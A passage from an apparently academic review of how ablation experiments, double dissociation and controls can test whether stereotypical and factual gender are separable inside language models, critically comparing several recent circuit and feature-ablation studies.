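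The choice of related task largely determines the result. If a circuit has a faithfulness of 0.85 on its own task and 0.11 on another, which is the median for two formal tasks, its ratio is 0.87. By this standard, nearly every circuit is highly specific. *Construct Validity* suggests the name task as the comparison for gendered pronouns and rejects factual recall as too easy. But the name task is also too remote for the question here, and the better comparison is "sister" prompts. If a "nurse" circuit scored 0.85 on its own prompts and 0.80 on "sister" prompts, the ratio would be only 0.06.

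The ratio also doesn't show how faithful the circuit is. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.10 on its own task and 0.04 on the other has a ratio of 0.6, which counts as strong specificity, even though the circuit explains only a tenth of the behaviour. So researchers should report both values of F for both circuits, because the "nurse" circuit may work on "sister" even if the "sister" circuit doesn't work on "nurse".

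Even a ratio of 0 shows only that the "nurse" circuit is sufficient for "sister". The model may have a second route for "sister" that would still work without that circuit, and researchers have to remove the circuit to find out.

### The crossed ablation table

In a crossed ablation, researchers ablate each circuit in turn and measure the effect on both behaviours. Here is an invented result, in percentage points by which the probability of the expected pronoun falls:

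| Circuit ablated | Loss on "nurse" | Loss on "sister" |
|---|---|---|
| Found with "nurse" | 30 | 28 |
| Found with "sister" | 25 | 35 |
| Random, equal size | 4 | 3 |

The full table shows that the "nurse" circuit matters almost as much for "sister" as for "nurse". Researchers who reported only the upper left cell and its control would miss this and conclude that they had found the source of the bias.

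Li and Subramani summarise such tables with a specificity gap. A task's gap is the accuracy lost on it when they ablate its own circuit, minus the average accuracy lost on it when they ablate the other tasks' circuits. In the invented table, the gap is 30 − 25 = 5 points for "nurse" and 35 − 28 = 7 points for "sister". Each gap compares entries within a column, which avoids comparing losses on different tasks that might be on different scales.

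They measured the results below on 200 held-out examples for each of the six tasks. For mean ablation, they averaged over corrupted prompts. Recurrence is the share of a single example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.

| | Coarse, EAP-IG | Coarse, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity gap, zero ablation | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
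| Specificity gap, mean ablation | 1.6 points | 6.9 points | 36.1 points | 30.7 points |
| Median recurrence across examples | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |

The coarse circuits are nearly the same from one example to the next, but removing a task's own circuit harms performance on that task barely more than removing another task's circuit does. Neuron circuits are more specific to their tasks but less consistent across examples. Only about 4% of the neurons that matter for a typical example belong to the task's circuit. In Gemma 2 2B, the only model where Li and Subramani tested sparse autoencoder features, the features were about as specific as neurons and, on average, only somewhat more consistent.

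The gap can be close to zero simply because the ablation removes too much of the model. Setting most of a model's MLP blocks to zero presumably breaks it, and if accuracy on a task drops to zero whichever circuit is removed, the gap is zero regardless of how the model works. Li and Subramani therefore also split each pair of coarse circuits into a shared part and two exclusive parts, and ablated them separately. Ablating the shared part did the most damage for every task except addition. Ablating the parts exclusive to addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, ablating the exclusive parts hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

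A large gap can also mislead, because it averages over the other tasks. Suppose a task's score drops 60 points when its own circuit is removed, 60 points when the circuit of a closely related task is removed, and 10 points when the circuit of any one of four unrelated tasks is removed. The average drop for the other five circuits is 20 points, so the gap is 40 points, even though the task isn't separable from the related one. The neuron circuits' gap of 29.4 points is good evidence that neurons distinguish addition from science questions, but much weaker evidence that they would distinguish "nurse" from "sister".

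Low recurrence raises a different problem, because neurons that matter for "nurse" may be specific to the word and not to stereotypes. Ablating them would then spare "sister" but also leave the stereotype about secretaries intact. A consensus circuit can capture very little, as in the name task. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the 256 features that most examples had in common left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top features made the correct name far less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the right name differ from example to example.

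### Double dissociation

The crossed table has a long history in the study of brain damage. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber argued in 1955 that one patient is not enough to show that the temporal lobes are specifically for vision. A patient with damage there might lose the ability to tell shapes apart by sight but keep it by touch because touch depends on the same area and is less vulnerable. Teuber therefore asked for a second patient, with damage elsewhere and the opposite pattern. Together, the two patients form a double dissociation, a pair of results in which one intervention impairs A but not B, and another impairs B but not A.

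Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), sets out how Tim Shallice refined this argument in 1988. Suppose both tasks depend on one resource, and damage reduces it. Performance on each task falls as the resource shrinks, or at least never rises, but the two tasks may fall at different rates. Then two patients with different amounts of the same damage can look like a double dissociation:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
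|---|---|---|
| Patient A, mild damage | 95% | 70% |
| Patient B, severe damage | 5% | 20% |

A can do better on task 1 than on task 2, and B better on task 2 than on task 1, only because task 1 tolerates mild damage and then collapses. Shallice calls this a resource artefact. To exclude it, A must do better than B on task 1, and B must do better than A on task 2. A single resource can't produce this crossover, because the task 1 result would mean that A has more of the resource left, and the task 2 result would mean that B has more.

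In a network, two ablations replace the two patients. There is a crossover for gender if the first ablation harms "nurse" more than the second does, and the second harms "sister" more than the first does. The invented table above shows a crossover, with losses of 30 against 25 for "nurse" and 28 against 35 for "sister". But the differences are small, and each ablation badly harms both behaviours. The constructs are separable only if each ablation also leaves one behaviour nearly intact.

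Whether a behaviour is "nearly intact" depends on how it is measured. In the network with a single scale, "sister" has log-odds of 4 for "she" and "nurse" has 1.5. Subtracting 1.5 from both changes them equally in log-odds, but the probability of "she" falls by 32 percentage points for "nurse" and only 6 for "sister". Subtracting slightly more than 1.5 would make the model prefer "he" for "nurse" but still "she" for "sister", so a score that counted only the preferred pronoun would show a perfect dissociation. Researchers should report at least log-odds and probabilities, and be suspicious of a dissociation that appears in only one of them.

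A crossover is less sensitive to the choice of scale. For any one prompt, switching from probabilities to log-odds never changes which of two ablations leaves "she" more likely, but it can change which ablation has the higher average over many prompts.

### Double dissociation without separate parts

Shallice's argument rules out a single resource that shrinks by degrees, but other systems without a clean division can also produce a crossover. Davies describes a system in which both tasks use the same two modules, but task 1 depends more on the first and task 2 more on the second. Partial damage to one module then produces the opposite pattern to partial damage to the other. Shallice also pointed out that two patients with blind spots in different parts of the visual field form a double dissociation, although nobody would say that vision at 9 degrees from the centre and vision at 15 degrees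 are different faculties.

Language models present similar blind spots. If different neurons matter for "nurse" and for "sister", there will be a double dissociation, but there may also be one between "nurse" and "secretary", even though both are stereotyped. A useful check is to split the stereotyped nouns into two random halves and look for a dissociation between them. If it is as large as the one between stereotypical and factual gender, the result reflects differences between individual words rather than between the two kinds of gender information.

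Two interventions can produce a crossover even when both act on the same single scale. Subtracting 1.5 lowers the probability of "she" after "nurse" to 0.50, while shrinking the scale to a fifth lowers it to 0.57. After "sister", the subtraction lowers it only to 0.92, while the shrinking lowers it to 0.69. Including a noun like "pilot" would reveal this, because the subtraction strengthens its stereotype.

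Plaut (1995) gave the best-known counterexample in *Double Dissociation without Modularity*. He used a small network that he and Tim Shallice had trained to pronounce 40 written words by way of their meanings. Patients show a double dissociation between abstract and concrete words. One could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, and another could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. The network reproduced this pattern, even though no part of it was reserved for either kind of word.

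Damage to the network's connections from letters to meaning mostly affected abstract words, and damage to its recurrent connections mostly affected concrete words. *Commentary on Thomas* attributes this difference to concrete words having more features of meaning. They could therefore make better use of the recurrent connections, which tidy up a partly correct meaning, and depended less on the connections from letters.

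Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), replies that the two damaged sites do contribute differently to the two kinds of word, and that the dispute is mainly about whether to call them "modules", which is a matter of taste. He also warns that small networks produce spurious dissociations. In his simulations with 30 hidden units, a single unit's contribution to an output was often larger than that output's total input, so each unit acted like its own module. This rarely happened with 100 hidden units. In his earlier work with Nick Chater, apparent double dissociations turned into single ones as the networks grew.

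Double dissociations can also arise by chance. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, trained a simpler network with no hidden layer, made 100 copies from ten training runs, and removed a random 10% to 80% of one set of connections. When they damaged the connections from letters to meaning, most copies did worse on abstract words than on concrete ones, but some did the reverse. Damage to the same set of connections therefore produced both halves of a double dissociation. Juola and Plunkett, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000), likewise describe the double dissociations in their network as the two tails of a bell curve. Anyone who tries enough ablations and reports only the two most extreme is likely to find a double dissociation.

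Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a reliable general principle for discovering cognitive structure, and that each case needs judging on its merits. Davies thinks careful researchers never treated double dissociation as proof. He sees it as evidence that can favour one explanation over another, like evidence in the rest of science.

These criticisms count against inferring a distinct gender bias module from a double dissociation, and so against calling a set of components "the gender bias circuit". They are less damaging to the claim that an ablation can repair the model. If an ablation reliably removes stereotypes on new prompts and leaves knowledge of factual gender intact, it is useful and the two constructs are separable in the sense used here, even if the model has no separate module for either. The result has to hold on new prompts because an ablation chosen from the tail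 of a bell curve of effects usually won't repeat its success.

### Controls

Removing any part of a network does some damage, so every ablation needs a comparison with ablations of random sets of the same size and the same mix of heads, MLP blocks or neurons. Li and Subramani studied OLMo-2-1B, a small model with 272 heads and MLP blocks, and found that in its final training stage, ablating a random set of components harmed a multiple-choice task about colours as much as ablating the task's 10% circuit did. One random set isn't enough, because the damage varies from set to set. Researchers should draw many and check whether the real ablation's effect falls outside the range of the random ones, both for each behaviour alone and for the difference between the two.

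A matched control isn't always possible. The EAP-IG circuits in Gemma 2 2B include most of its 26 MLP blocks, so too few remain outside them to form a random set of the same composition. This weakens the evidence that those circuits matter more than a random set.

The choice between zero and mean ablation can also affect the result. Hanna and colleagues criticise two 2024 studies that claimed to find a language region in language models by setting parameters or neurons to zero. Some neurons have values up to 20 times larger than others in their layer, and setting them to zero is likely to disable the model whatever their function. A search that selects neurons by differences in activity is especially likely to include these large-valued neurons. In Li and Subramani's experiments, however, the choice made little difference to the conclusions. At the main settings, the accuracy losses under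 the two methods correlated at 0.97 for coarse circuits and at 0.80 or more for neurons.

Mean ablation for gender also requires choosing which prompts to average over. An average over prompts about women would leave female gender in place, so the prompts should include equal numbers of male and female nouns.

Networks also compensate for damage. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that later components partly make up for an ablated attention head, by an amount that varies from input to input. A head may therefore carry gender for both "nurse" and "sister" but appear to matter only for "nurse", because a backup takes over for "sister". Ablating the head would still reduce the bias while sparing factual gender, but it wouldn't show that the head has nothing to do with factual gender. Researchers can find backups by ablating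 components in pairs. If removing either of two heads has little effect but removing both does great damage, each compensates for the loss of the other.

The opposite error is possible too. Hu and colleagues mention that suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches stops their song at once, whereas permanent damage to it has only a temporary effect. The sudden loss disrupts other regions that can produce song without it once they have adjusted. An ablation is always sudden in this sense, unless researchers retrain the model and test it again.

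The comparison should use nouns of similar frequency and, where possible, similar initial strength of pronoun preference. Bullinaria found that damaged networks keep frequent and regular items longest, and that a large enough difference in frequency can reverse the effect of regularity. If "sister" is more common in the training data than the stereotyped nouns, or has a stronger preference to begin with, its preference for "she" may survive an ablation for that reason alone.

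Testing on new prompts from the same template shows that a result is repeatable, but the result may still depend on the template. In the name task, the features that the examples had in common represented little besides the template. The held-out test set should therefore use different nouns and sentence structures, and preferably include a benchmark that someone else wrote.

Finally, testing one intervention strength gives only one point on an unknown curve. Li and Subramani's gap for neuron circuits under EAP-IG fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points when they took the top 30% of neurons per example instead of the top 10%. It is better to vary the number of ablated components, or the strength of a steering vector, from nothing to complete removal, and to plot the loss on "sister" against the loss on "nurse". If both behaviours depend on one quantity that the interventions reduce, all the points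 will lie on a single rising curve. A double dissociation will appear as points well off the curve on both sides. The plot also allows a fair comparison of two repairs, at the strengths where they remove the same amount of bias.

### A short protocol

1. Define both constructs and choose a measure for each. State in advance which result would count as separation, for instance that the bias score falls by at least half while accuracy on factual gender falls by at most two points. *Construct Validity* asks for the measure, the threshold and the dataset before anyone collects data, and knows of no published circuit paper that has given them.
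2. Write prompts for both constructs with the same templates. Match the nouns for frequency and initial strength, and include male and female nouns of both kinds.
3. Search for both circuits with two methods that rest on different assumptions, and do the same for an unrelated task. Check that the methods agree about one task more than one method's circuits agree across tasks.
4. Run each circuit on the other construct's prompts, and report both faithfulness scores along with the selectivity ratio.
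5. Ablate each circuit and measure both behaviours. Repeat this with zero and mean ablation, with many random sets of matching size and type, and over the full range of strengths.
6. Look for a crossover within the columns of the table, in probabilities and in log-odds. Compare it with the dissociation between two random halves of the same construct.
7. Repeat the successful interventions on new nouns, new templates and another benchmark.
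8. Call the constructs separable if each can change substantially while the other stays nearly the same on the held-out data. If every intervention changes both, call them entangled, and list the interventions and the kinds of component that the search covered.

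## Stereotypical and factual gender in language models: the experiments

Few studies have measured gender bias and gender knowledge under the same intervention, and the two most detailed ones disagree. Veloso and Schütze concluded that bias and knowledge are severely entangled in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B. Shan and Mueller (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, concluded that stereotypes and the recognition of gender are independent in Gemma-2-9B. Veloso and Schütze's conclusion holds for the ablations they tried, though a gentler ablation did less damage. Shan and Mueller's conclusion rests on a change in gender bias that may amount to three altered answers.

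### Earlier attempts to measure both

*DiFair* (Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar, 2023) is a benchmark of 2,506 sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit, each with one gendered word blanked out. In 984 of them, another word determines the gender, so the model should clearly prefer one gender. In the other 1,522, nothing in the sentence determines it, so the model should give both genders similar probabilities. Each group's score is based on the average difference in probability between the model's most likely masculine word and its most likely feminine word. A large difference is good in the first group but bad in the second. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two group scores, which is low if either one is low.

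A human annotator scored 93.85 out of 100, and the best of twelve models, XLNet-large, scored 70.01. Small models trained to imitate BERT and RoBERTa scored 20 to 30 points higher than the originals on the neutral sentences, but over 25 points lower on the sentences with a settled gender. They were also worse at filling in blanks. On the sentences with a settled gender, DistilBERT's first guess was a male or female word 58% of the time, compared with 80% for BERT. A model that gives both genders little probability has only a small gap between them, so it looks neutral. Zakizadeh and colleagues also found that debiasing methods usually reduced gender knowledge.

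DiFair measures the size of the gap between the probabilities of male and female words but ignores its direction, so a model that confidently wrote "he" about every sister would score as well as one that wrote "she".

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022), in *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, tried to separate factual gender from gender bias inside the model. They used orthogonal probes, which rotate a model's embeddings so that individual dimensions can be used to predict a given property. They found dimensions for both factual gender and bias, and could reduce the bias of gender-neutral profession names by filtering the embeddings.

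Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, then adapted the model itself with 2DAMA, a method designed to reduce stereotypes while preserving factual gender. They report that it does both in English and also reduces stereotypes in translation. Translation is demanding because German, for example, has different words for a male and a female doctor, so a translator has to follow a "she" elsewhere in the sentence without letting the stereotype decide. If these results hold up, methods that aim at both goals can at least partly separate the two constructs. Most of the evidence for entanglement comes from plain ablation, which doesn't aim to preserve factual gender.

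### The prompts in GKnow

GKnow combines five kinds of clue with five kinds of answer. Veloso and Schütze call a prompt stereotypical if either the clue or the answer is a stereotype, and factual otherwise:

| Answer to predict | Pronoun as clue | Gender word as clue | Name as clue | Factual noun as clue | Stereotyped noun as clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun ("she") | – | factual | factual | factual | stereotypical |
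| Gender word ("female") | factual | – | factual | factual | stereotypical |
| Name ("Mary") | factual | factual | – | factual | stereotypical |
| Factual noun ("mother") | factual | factual | factual | – | stereotypical |
| Stereotyped noun ("nurse") | stereotypical | stereotypical | stereotypical | stereotypical | – |

The experiments used 6,992 of the full benchmark's 91,490 prompts. The circuit analysis covers only the first two rows, because in the other three the models gave the expected answers a probability of about 0.2% or less.

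The distinction between fact and stereotype is unclear for some words. "Maidservant" is listed as a factual noun, but "maid" as a stereotyped occupation. The stereotyped adjectives include "feminine" and "masculine", so a model that calls a feminine person female is scored as stereotyping. These are only a few of about a hundred stereotyped terms, so they can't explain much of the overlap.

Llama also shows some stereotypes only weakly. It gave "she" an average probability of 15% after a stereotypically feminine subject, but gave "he" 55% after a stereotypically masculine one. For factual nouns, the figures were 55% for "she" and 66% for "he". This fits van der Wal's suggestion that models may have a general male default in addition to stereotypes about particular jobs.

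### Do the circuits differ?

For each kind of prompt, Veloso and Schütze used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.8. They also scored each MLP neuron and took the top 100. The table gives the overlaps in Llama, as Jaccard similarities for circuits and as counts for neurons. Here, "fact" means nouns like "sister", and "stereotype" means nouns like "nurse".

| Pair compared | Components | Connections | Neurons shared, out of 100 |
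|---|---|---|---|
| Fact and stereotype, both answered with pronouns | 0.66 | 0.46 | 70 |
| Fact and stereotype, both answered with gender words | 0.84 | 0.42 | 57 |
| Stereotype, answered with pronouns and with gender words | 0.56 | 0.11 | 9 |
| Fact, answered with pronouns and with gender words | 0.47 | 0.14 | 11 |

If we treat the two kinds of answer as two methods of measuring the same construct, these results form a multitrait-multimethod matrix. The matrix fails Campbell and Fiske's main condition because two constructs measured by one method share far more neurons than one construct measured by two methods. The neurons that matter for stereotypes when the answer is "she" are almost entirely different from those that matter when the answer is "female". Olmo has the same pattern, with 84 and 76 shared neurons in the first two rows and 22 in each of the last two.

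The low numbers in the last two rows also rule out the possibility that the others are high only because EAP-IG returns much the same connections whatever the prompts. A similarity of 0.42 to 0.46 is about as high as Hanna and colleagues found for their most similar pair of tasks. But GKnow has no task unrelated to gender, so some of the shared parts may handle the sentence template or the type of answer rather than gender.

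When Llama answers with a pronoun, the circuit for the factual noun "sister" resembles the one for the name "Mary" (0.57 of connections) more than the one for the stereotyped noun "nurse" (0.46). When it answers with a gender word such as "female", the circuit for "sister" is closer to the one for "nurse" (0.42) than to the one for "Mary" (0.17). In that case, Llama seems to process names differently from nouns, and "sister" and "nurse" similarly.

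Cross-task faithfulness points the same way. The last column gives the selectivity ratio, where 0 means no selectivity:

| Llama circuit | Faithfulness on its own prompts | Faithfulness on the other construct | Selectivity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype, pronouns | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| Fact, pronouns | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Stereotype, gender words | 0.80 | 0.83 | −0.04 |
| Fact, gender words | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.12 |

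None of these circuits should be called a "stereotype circuit". The circuit for stereotypes with gender words does slightly better on facts than on stereotypes.

Veloso and Schütze highlight a more dramatic result. The circuit for predicting gender words from stereotyped nouns reaches a faithfulness of 1.0 when the clue is a pronoun, as in "She identifies as", while that task's own circuit reaches only 0.91. On its own this is weak evidence of sharing, because a large enough circuit can do any task, since the whole model has a faithfulness of 1 on all of them. The two circuits have a similarity of only 0.08 in their connections, which could happen if the stereotype circuit were about twelve times as large and contained the other one. The circuit for pronoun clues reaches only 0.42 on stereotypes.

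The table of ratios has a similar asymmetry. Stereotype circuits reproduce nearly all of the factual behaviour, but factual circuits reproduce less of the stereotypical behaviour. The same is true in Olmo. Perhaps the model needs extra connections to get from "nurse" to "she" that it doesn't need for "sister". Those connections would be the obvious target for a selective repair, but Veloso and Schütze ablated only neurons.

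The choice of corrupted prompts may also have inflated the overlap. In both the factual and the stereotypical searches, the corrupted prompt usually replaced the noun with a plain word for the opposite gender, such as "woman" for a male noun. The search for stereotypes was therefore partly a search for factual gender. Contrasting two stereotyped nouns, such as "nurse" and "pilot", would have avoided this.

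### Switching off 50 neurons

The neuron experiments don't have this problem, because they need no corrupted prompt. Veloso and Schütze scored each neuron with integrated gradients, which averages slopes as EAP-IG does, but over the neuron's activity as it rises from zero to its normal value. They then zeroed the neurons that scored highest for predicting gender words from stereotyped nouns, because someone trying to remove stereotypes would choose those.

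Here are the results for 50 neurons in Llama. Each row adds to about 100, so the figures are shares of the probability the model gives to three candidate answers. The neutral answer is "they" or "person".

| | Expected gender | Opposite gender | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes, before | 67.66 | 28.90 | 3.43 |
| Stereotypes, after | 47.03 | 23.81 | 29.16 |
| Facts, before | 91.49 | 7.17 | 1.33 |
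| Facts, after | 79.86 | 12.38 | 7.77 |

Bias is a preference for one gender over the other, and the ablation hardly changes that preference on stereotypes. The log-odds of the expected gender against the opposite one fall from ln(67.66/28.90) = 0.85 to ln(47.03/23.81) = 0.68 on stereotypes, and four times as much on facts, from 2.55 to 1.86. The ablation looks selective for stereotypes if we measure only the expected answer, which falls by 20.6 points on stereotypes and 11.6 on facts.

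This is arithmetic on the averages that Veloso and Schütze report, and averaging the log-odds of individual prompts could give a somewhat different result. The percentages in their results also suggest that the test had only about 80 stereotypical and 182 factual prompts. Still, other measures agree that the ablation is not very selective:

| Measure (Llama, 50 neurons) | Fall on stereotypes or neutral sentences | Fall on facts |
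|---|---|---|
| Share of the expected answer | 20.6 points | 11.6 points |
| Log-odds of expected against opposite gender | 0.17, or 20% | 0.68, or 27% |
| Gap in probability between the genders, GKnow | 66% | 59% |
| Gap in probability between the genders, DiFair | 66% | 66% |

On the DiFair sentences, the ablation shrank the gap between the genders by two thirds, whether or not the sentence determined the gender. The neutral score rose from 93.5 to 97.8, which would count as an improvement on a bias benchmark. But the score for sentences that determine the gender fell from 45.6 to 15.3, so the overall DiFair score for this small subset would drop from about 61 to 26.

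Most of the probability that the stereotyped answer lost went to the neutral answer. The odds of a neutral answer rose about twelvefold on stereotypes and about sixfold on facts, so the ablation was somewhat selective. It was also useful, since "they" is a good pronoun for a nurse. But of the probability that remained on gendered answers for stereotyped nouns, 66% went to the expected gender, compared with 70% before. On about one in ten factual prompts, the model no longer preferred the right answer.

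The method of choosing neurons may explain this. Integrated gradients finds neurons that raise the probability of "female", including neurons that promote any gender word in that kind of sentence. Switching those off would make both "female" and "male" less likely, and both probabilities did fall on stereotypes. Some neurons that matter for pronouns also seem to have little to do with gender. Three that Veloso and Schütze list for Llama separate "his" or "him" from "he", which is a difference of grammatical case. A neuron in the last layer of Olmo looks more like a shared gender variable. It opposes "she", "her" and "woman" to "spokesman" and "Brothers", and is among the important neurons for both factual and stereotypical pronoun prompts.

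Ablating five neurons in Olmo also damaged its grammar. Veloso and Schütze counted the types of words among the model's ten most likely continuations of stereotypical pronoun prompts. After the ablation, personal pronouns fell from 308 to 130 and base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344, though a verb makes no sense after "The nurse is nice, isn't".

### Controls and gentler ablations

Veloso and Schütze used random neurons as a control. Switching off 10 or 50 random neurons in Llama changed no average by more than 0.02 points, so the effects above don't result from switching off just any 50 neurons. But this control is easy to pass, because Llama-3.1-8B has more than 450,000 MLP neurons and most of them presumably do nothing on a given short prompt. Switching off 50 neurons that matter for an unrelated task would have been a harder test, and could have shown whether the damage is specific to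 gender.

They also tried to preserve factual knowledge by ablating only neurons from the stereotypical set that were absent from the factual sets. Ablating 50 of these changed none of Llama's preferred answers and raised the expected answer on stereotypes by 0.3 points. So the neurons that matter for stereotypes seem to be mostly those shared with the factual sets. The filter may have caused part of this result, because it removes the highest-ranking neurons and keeps weaker ones.

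The results vary a lot with the model and the type of ablation. For 50 neurons, the expected answer lost the following number of points:

| Model and ablation | Stereotypes | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, zero | 20.6 | 11.6 |
| Llama, mean | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| Olmo, zero | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| Olmo, mean | 13.9 | 32.5 |

Mean ablation was far more destructive than zero ablation in Olmo but gentler in Llama. In Llama, both lower the log-odds on stereotypes to 0.68, so they remove the same amount of gender preference. But zero ablation lowers the log-odds on facts to 1.86, while mean ablation lowers them only to 2.21, which is half the damage. Nobody knows how much further a better intervention could reduce the damage. By the strict definition, stereotypical and factual gender are entangled in these two models under every ablation that had a noticeable effect, but removing the same amount of bias can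 do different amounts of damage to factual gender.

### The case for independence

Shan and Mueller gave Gemma-2-9B lists of eight words and asked it to label each one. To test legitimate recognition, they used 400 names, split equally among the combinations of race and gender, and had the model label them either as male or female or as one of four racial groups. They also had it label 41 professions by gender, race or level of education, and they treated any link between a profession and gender or race as a stereotype.

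They then removed sparse autoencoder features, 100 per layer. Attribution picks the features with the largest estimated effect on the model's answer, using integrated gradients. Correlation picks features that are active when a certain group is present. Shan and Mueller also tried the features that both methods picked, and the attribution features that correlation did not pick. The percentages below are relative changes:

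| Features removed | Change in profession bias | Change in name accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gender of names, attribution | gender bias −6.1% | +0.8% |
| Gender of professions, attribution | gender bias −3.5% | 0% |
| Race of names, attribution | race bias −34.2% | −2.1% |
| Race of professions, correlation | race bias +11.1% | −14.5% |
| Education of professions, attribution | education bias +75.5% | not reported |

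Shan and Mueller concluded from results like these that the mechanisms behind stereotypes and recognition are independent, and that gender bias is especially easy to remove cleanly.

The 6.1% change is too small to show that the two constructs are separable. That would require a substantial change in one of them, and neither changed much. An intervention that did nothing would also leave name accuracy intact.

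The effect looks even smaller once we know what the bias score means. For each profession, Shan and Mueller compared the model's labels with an equal split using KL divergence, the sum of P(c) log(P(c)/R(c)) over the labels c, where P is the model's distribution and R is the equal one. They don't specify the base of the logarithm, but base 2 fits their figures. (With natural logarithms, a score over four racial groups couldn't exceed 1.39, but one of their averages is 1.78.) The gender score then runs from 0, if the model labels a profession male as often as female, to 1, if it always gives the same label. Removing the gender features lowered the average from 0.686 to 0.644.

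Three professions account for nearly all of this fall. The scores for CEO and supervisor dropped by 0.54 each, and the score for cook dropped by 0.59. Each profession appeared eight times. If one of the eight labels differs from the rest, the score drops from 1 to 0.456, a fall of 0.54. If one label is invalid and one of the other seven differs from the rest, the fall is 0.59. So the headline result for gender probably comes from three changed labels out of about 328.

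Name accuracy rose from 87.3% to 88.0%, a difference of about 11 labels out of 1,600. Both tests count only the model's preferred label, so they could miss larger changes in probability in either direction.

Other results in the study are better evidence for separability. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the same method lowered gender bias by 24% and raised name accuracy slightly. Shan and Mueller also tested Gemma-2-9B on Winogender, a benchmark of 720 sentences in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 sentences, the pronoun's gender goes against the stereotype of the occupation. After they removed the attribution features for the gender of professions, accuracy on those 240 rose from 69.6% to 79.6%. Judging by the overall averages, accuracy on the other 480 stayed at about 83%. The ablation greatly reduced reliance on stereotypes, and the same kind of ablation had no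 effect on the accuracy of name labels.

All four ways of choosing features raised accuracy on the 240 Winogender sentences to between 78% and 80%, although two of them had slightly increased gender bias in the labelling test. If very different sets of features have nearly the same effect, random features might too, but Shan and Mueller's comparison doesn't include a random set as a control.

### Race, education and the order of the words

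The results for race come closer to a double dissociation. One ablation lowered race bias by a third and name accuracy by only 2%, while another lowered name accuracy by 14.5% without lowering the bias. But this pattern depended on the order of the label and the word, which makes it a weak basis for a repair. When the model had to write the label before the word instead of after it, every ablation increased race bias and reduced name accuracy. For gender in this format, attribution and correlation ablations lowered both bias and name accuracy.

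The education results show that the same method can destroy knowledge. Here "bias" means departure from the facts, because the reference was US labour statistics. After the attribution ablation, Gemma answered "Bachelor" for nearly everything. It had previously given teachers a bachelor's degree in 75% of cases and a master's in 25%, but now it gave them a bachelor's every time. Removing correlation features instead lowered the bias score by 30.7%, though even this may not be an improvement for every occupation. American lawyers normally need a doctoral-level law degree, and the model went from always giving lawyers a doctoral degree to doing so 43% of the time.

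The features with the highest attribution scores respond to dates and numbers, programming syntax and technical terms, so they don't look much like stereotypes. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model uses formal language as a stand-in for competence, and competence as a cue to gender and race. A simpler explanation is that these features help the model produce a neat list of words and labels. Removing the attribution features for the gender of professions raised the perplexity of the output by 70.5%, meaning the text was much less predictable to another language model. Shan and Mueller use perplexity as a measure of messy formatting.

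### Why the two studies disagree

| | Veloso and Schütze | Shan and Mueller |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-7B | Gemma-2-9B, with a check on Gemma-2-2B |
| Unit removed | 10 or 50 neurons in total | 100 sparse autoencoder features per layer |
| How they chose it | integrated gradients | integrated gradients or correlation |
| Measure of bias | probability of the stereotyped answer | how uneven the male and female labels are |
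| Neutral answer available | yes | no |
| Knowledge tested | nouns, names, pronouns and gender words | names |
| Random control | yes, in Llama | no |

The difference in results may come more from the knowledge tested than from the unit, even though features are supposed to be cleaner than neurons. Shan and Mueller never tested whether Gemma still knows that a sister is female. In Llama, of the top 100 neurons for predicting gender words from stereotyped nouns, 57 are also in the top 100 for factual nouns, but only 22 are in the top 100 for names. An ablation could therefore badly damage predictions from "sister" and have little effect on those from "Mary". If Gemma is similar, we would expect good accuracy on names even if stereotypes and factual nouns are thoroughly entangled.

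When the Llama ablation reduced stereotyped answers, most of the shift was to the neutral answers "they" and "person". Shan and Mueller's prompts allow only "Male" or "Female", so they can't show such a shift. Excluding neutral answers, the Llama ablation lowered the expected gender's share on stereotypes from 70% to 66%, also a small effect. The model's preference for one gender over the other therefore barely changed in either study. The studies differ mainly in what happened to knowledge, and they tested different knowledge.

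Running each study's ablation on the other's test would resolve much of the uncertainty. Shan and Mueller's features could be ablated and the model tested on GKnow, recording probabilities as well as preferred answers, with a random set of features ablated for comparison. For Llama, separate results for names and for nouns like "sister" would show whether names really are the easier case.

### Attention heads in an image model

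A third study, *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026), tested CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. CLIP guessed the occupations of people in 25,416 photos, covering 42 occupations, by finding the closest job title for each photo. It labelled 78% of the female doctors as nurses, compared with 39% of the male ones.

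To find the attention heads responsible for the bias, the researchers looked for those whose output was close to texts such as "woman" or "man" in CLIP's shared space for images and text. They then replaced the output of each of four heads, out of 384, with that head's average output. This lowered Cramér's V, a measure from 0 to 1 of how strongly the predicted occupation depends on gender, from 0.381 to 0.362. Accuracy rose from 64.3% to 64.7%. Doing the same to four heads drawn at random from the same layers left Cramér's V at 0.381 on average over ten draws.

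The reduction is small overall but large for doctors. The share of female doctors that CLIP labelled correctly rose from 13% to 30%, and ablating a single head in the last layer produced most of the change. Overall accuracy for doctors rose by 7.6 points, while accuracy for nurses fell by 5.4. Yasser and colleagues don't recommend the ablation as a repair, because it can shift errors from one group to another.

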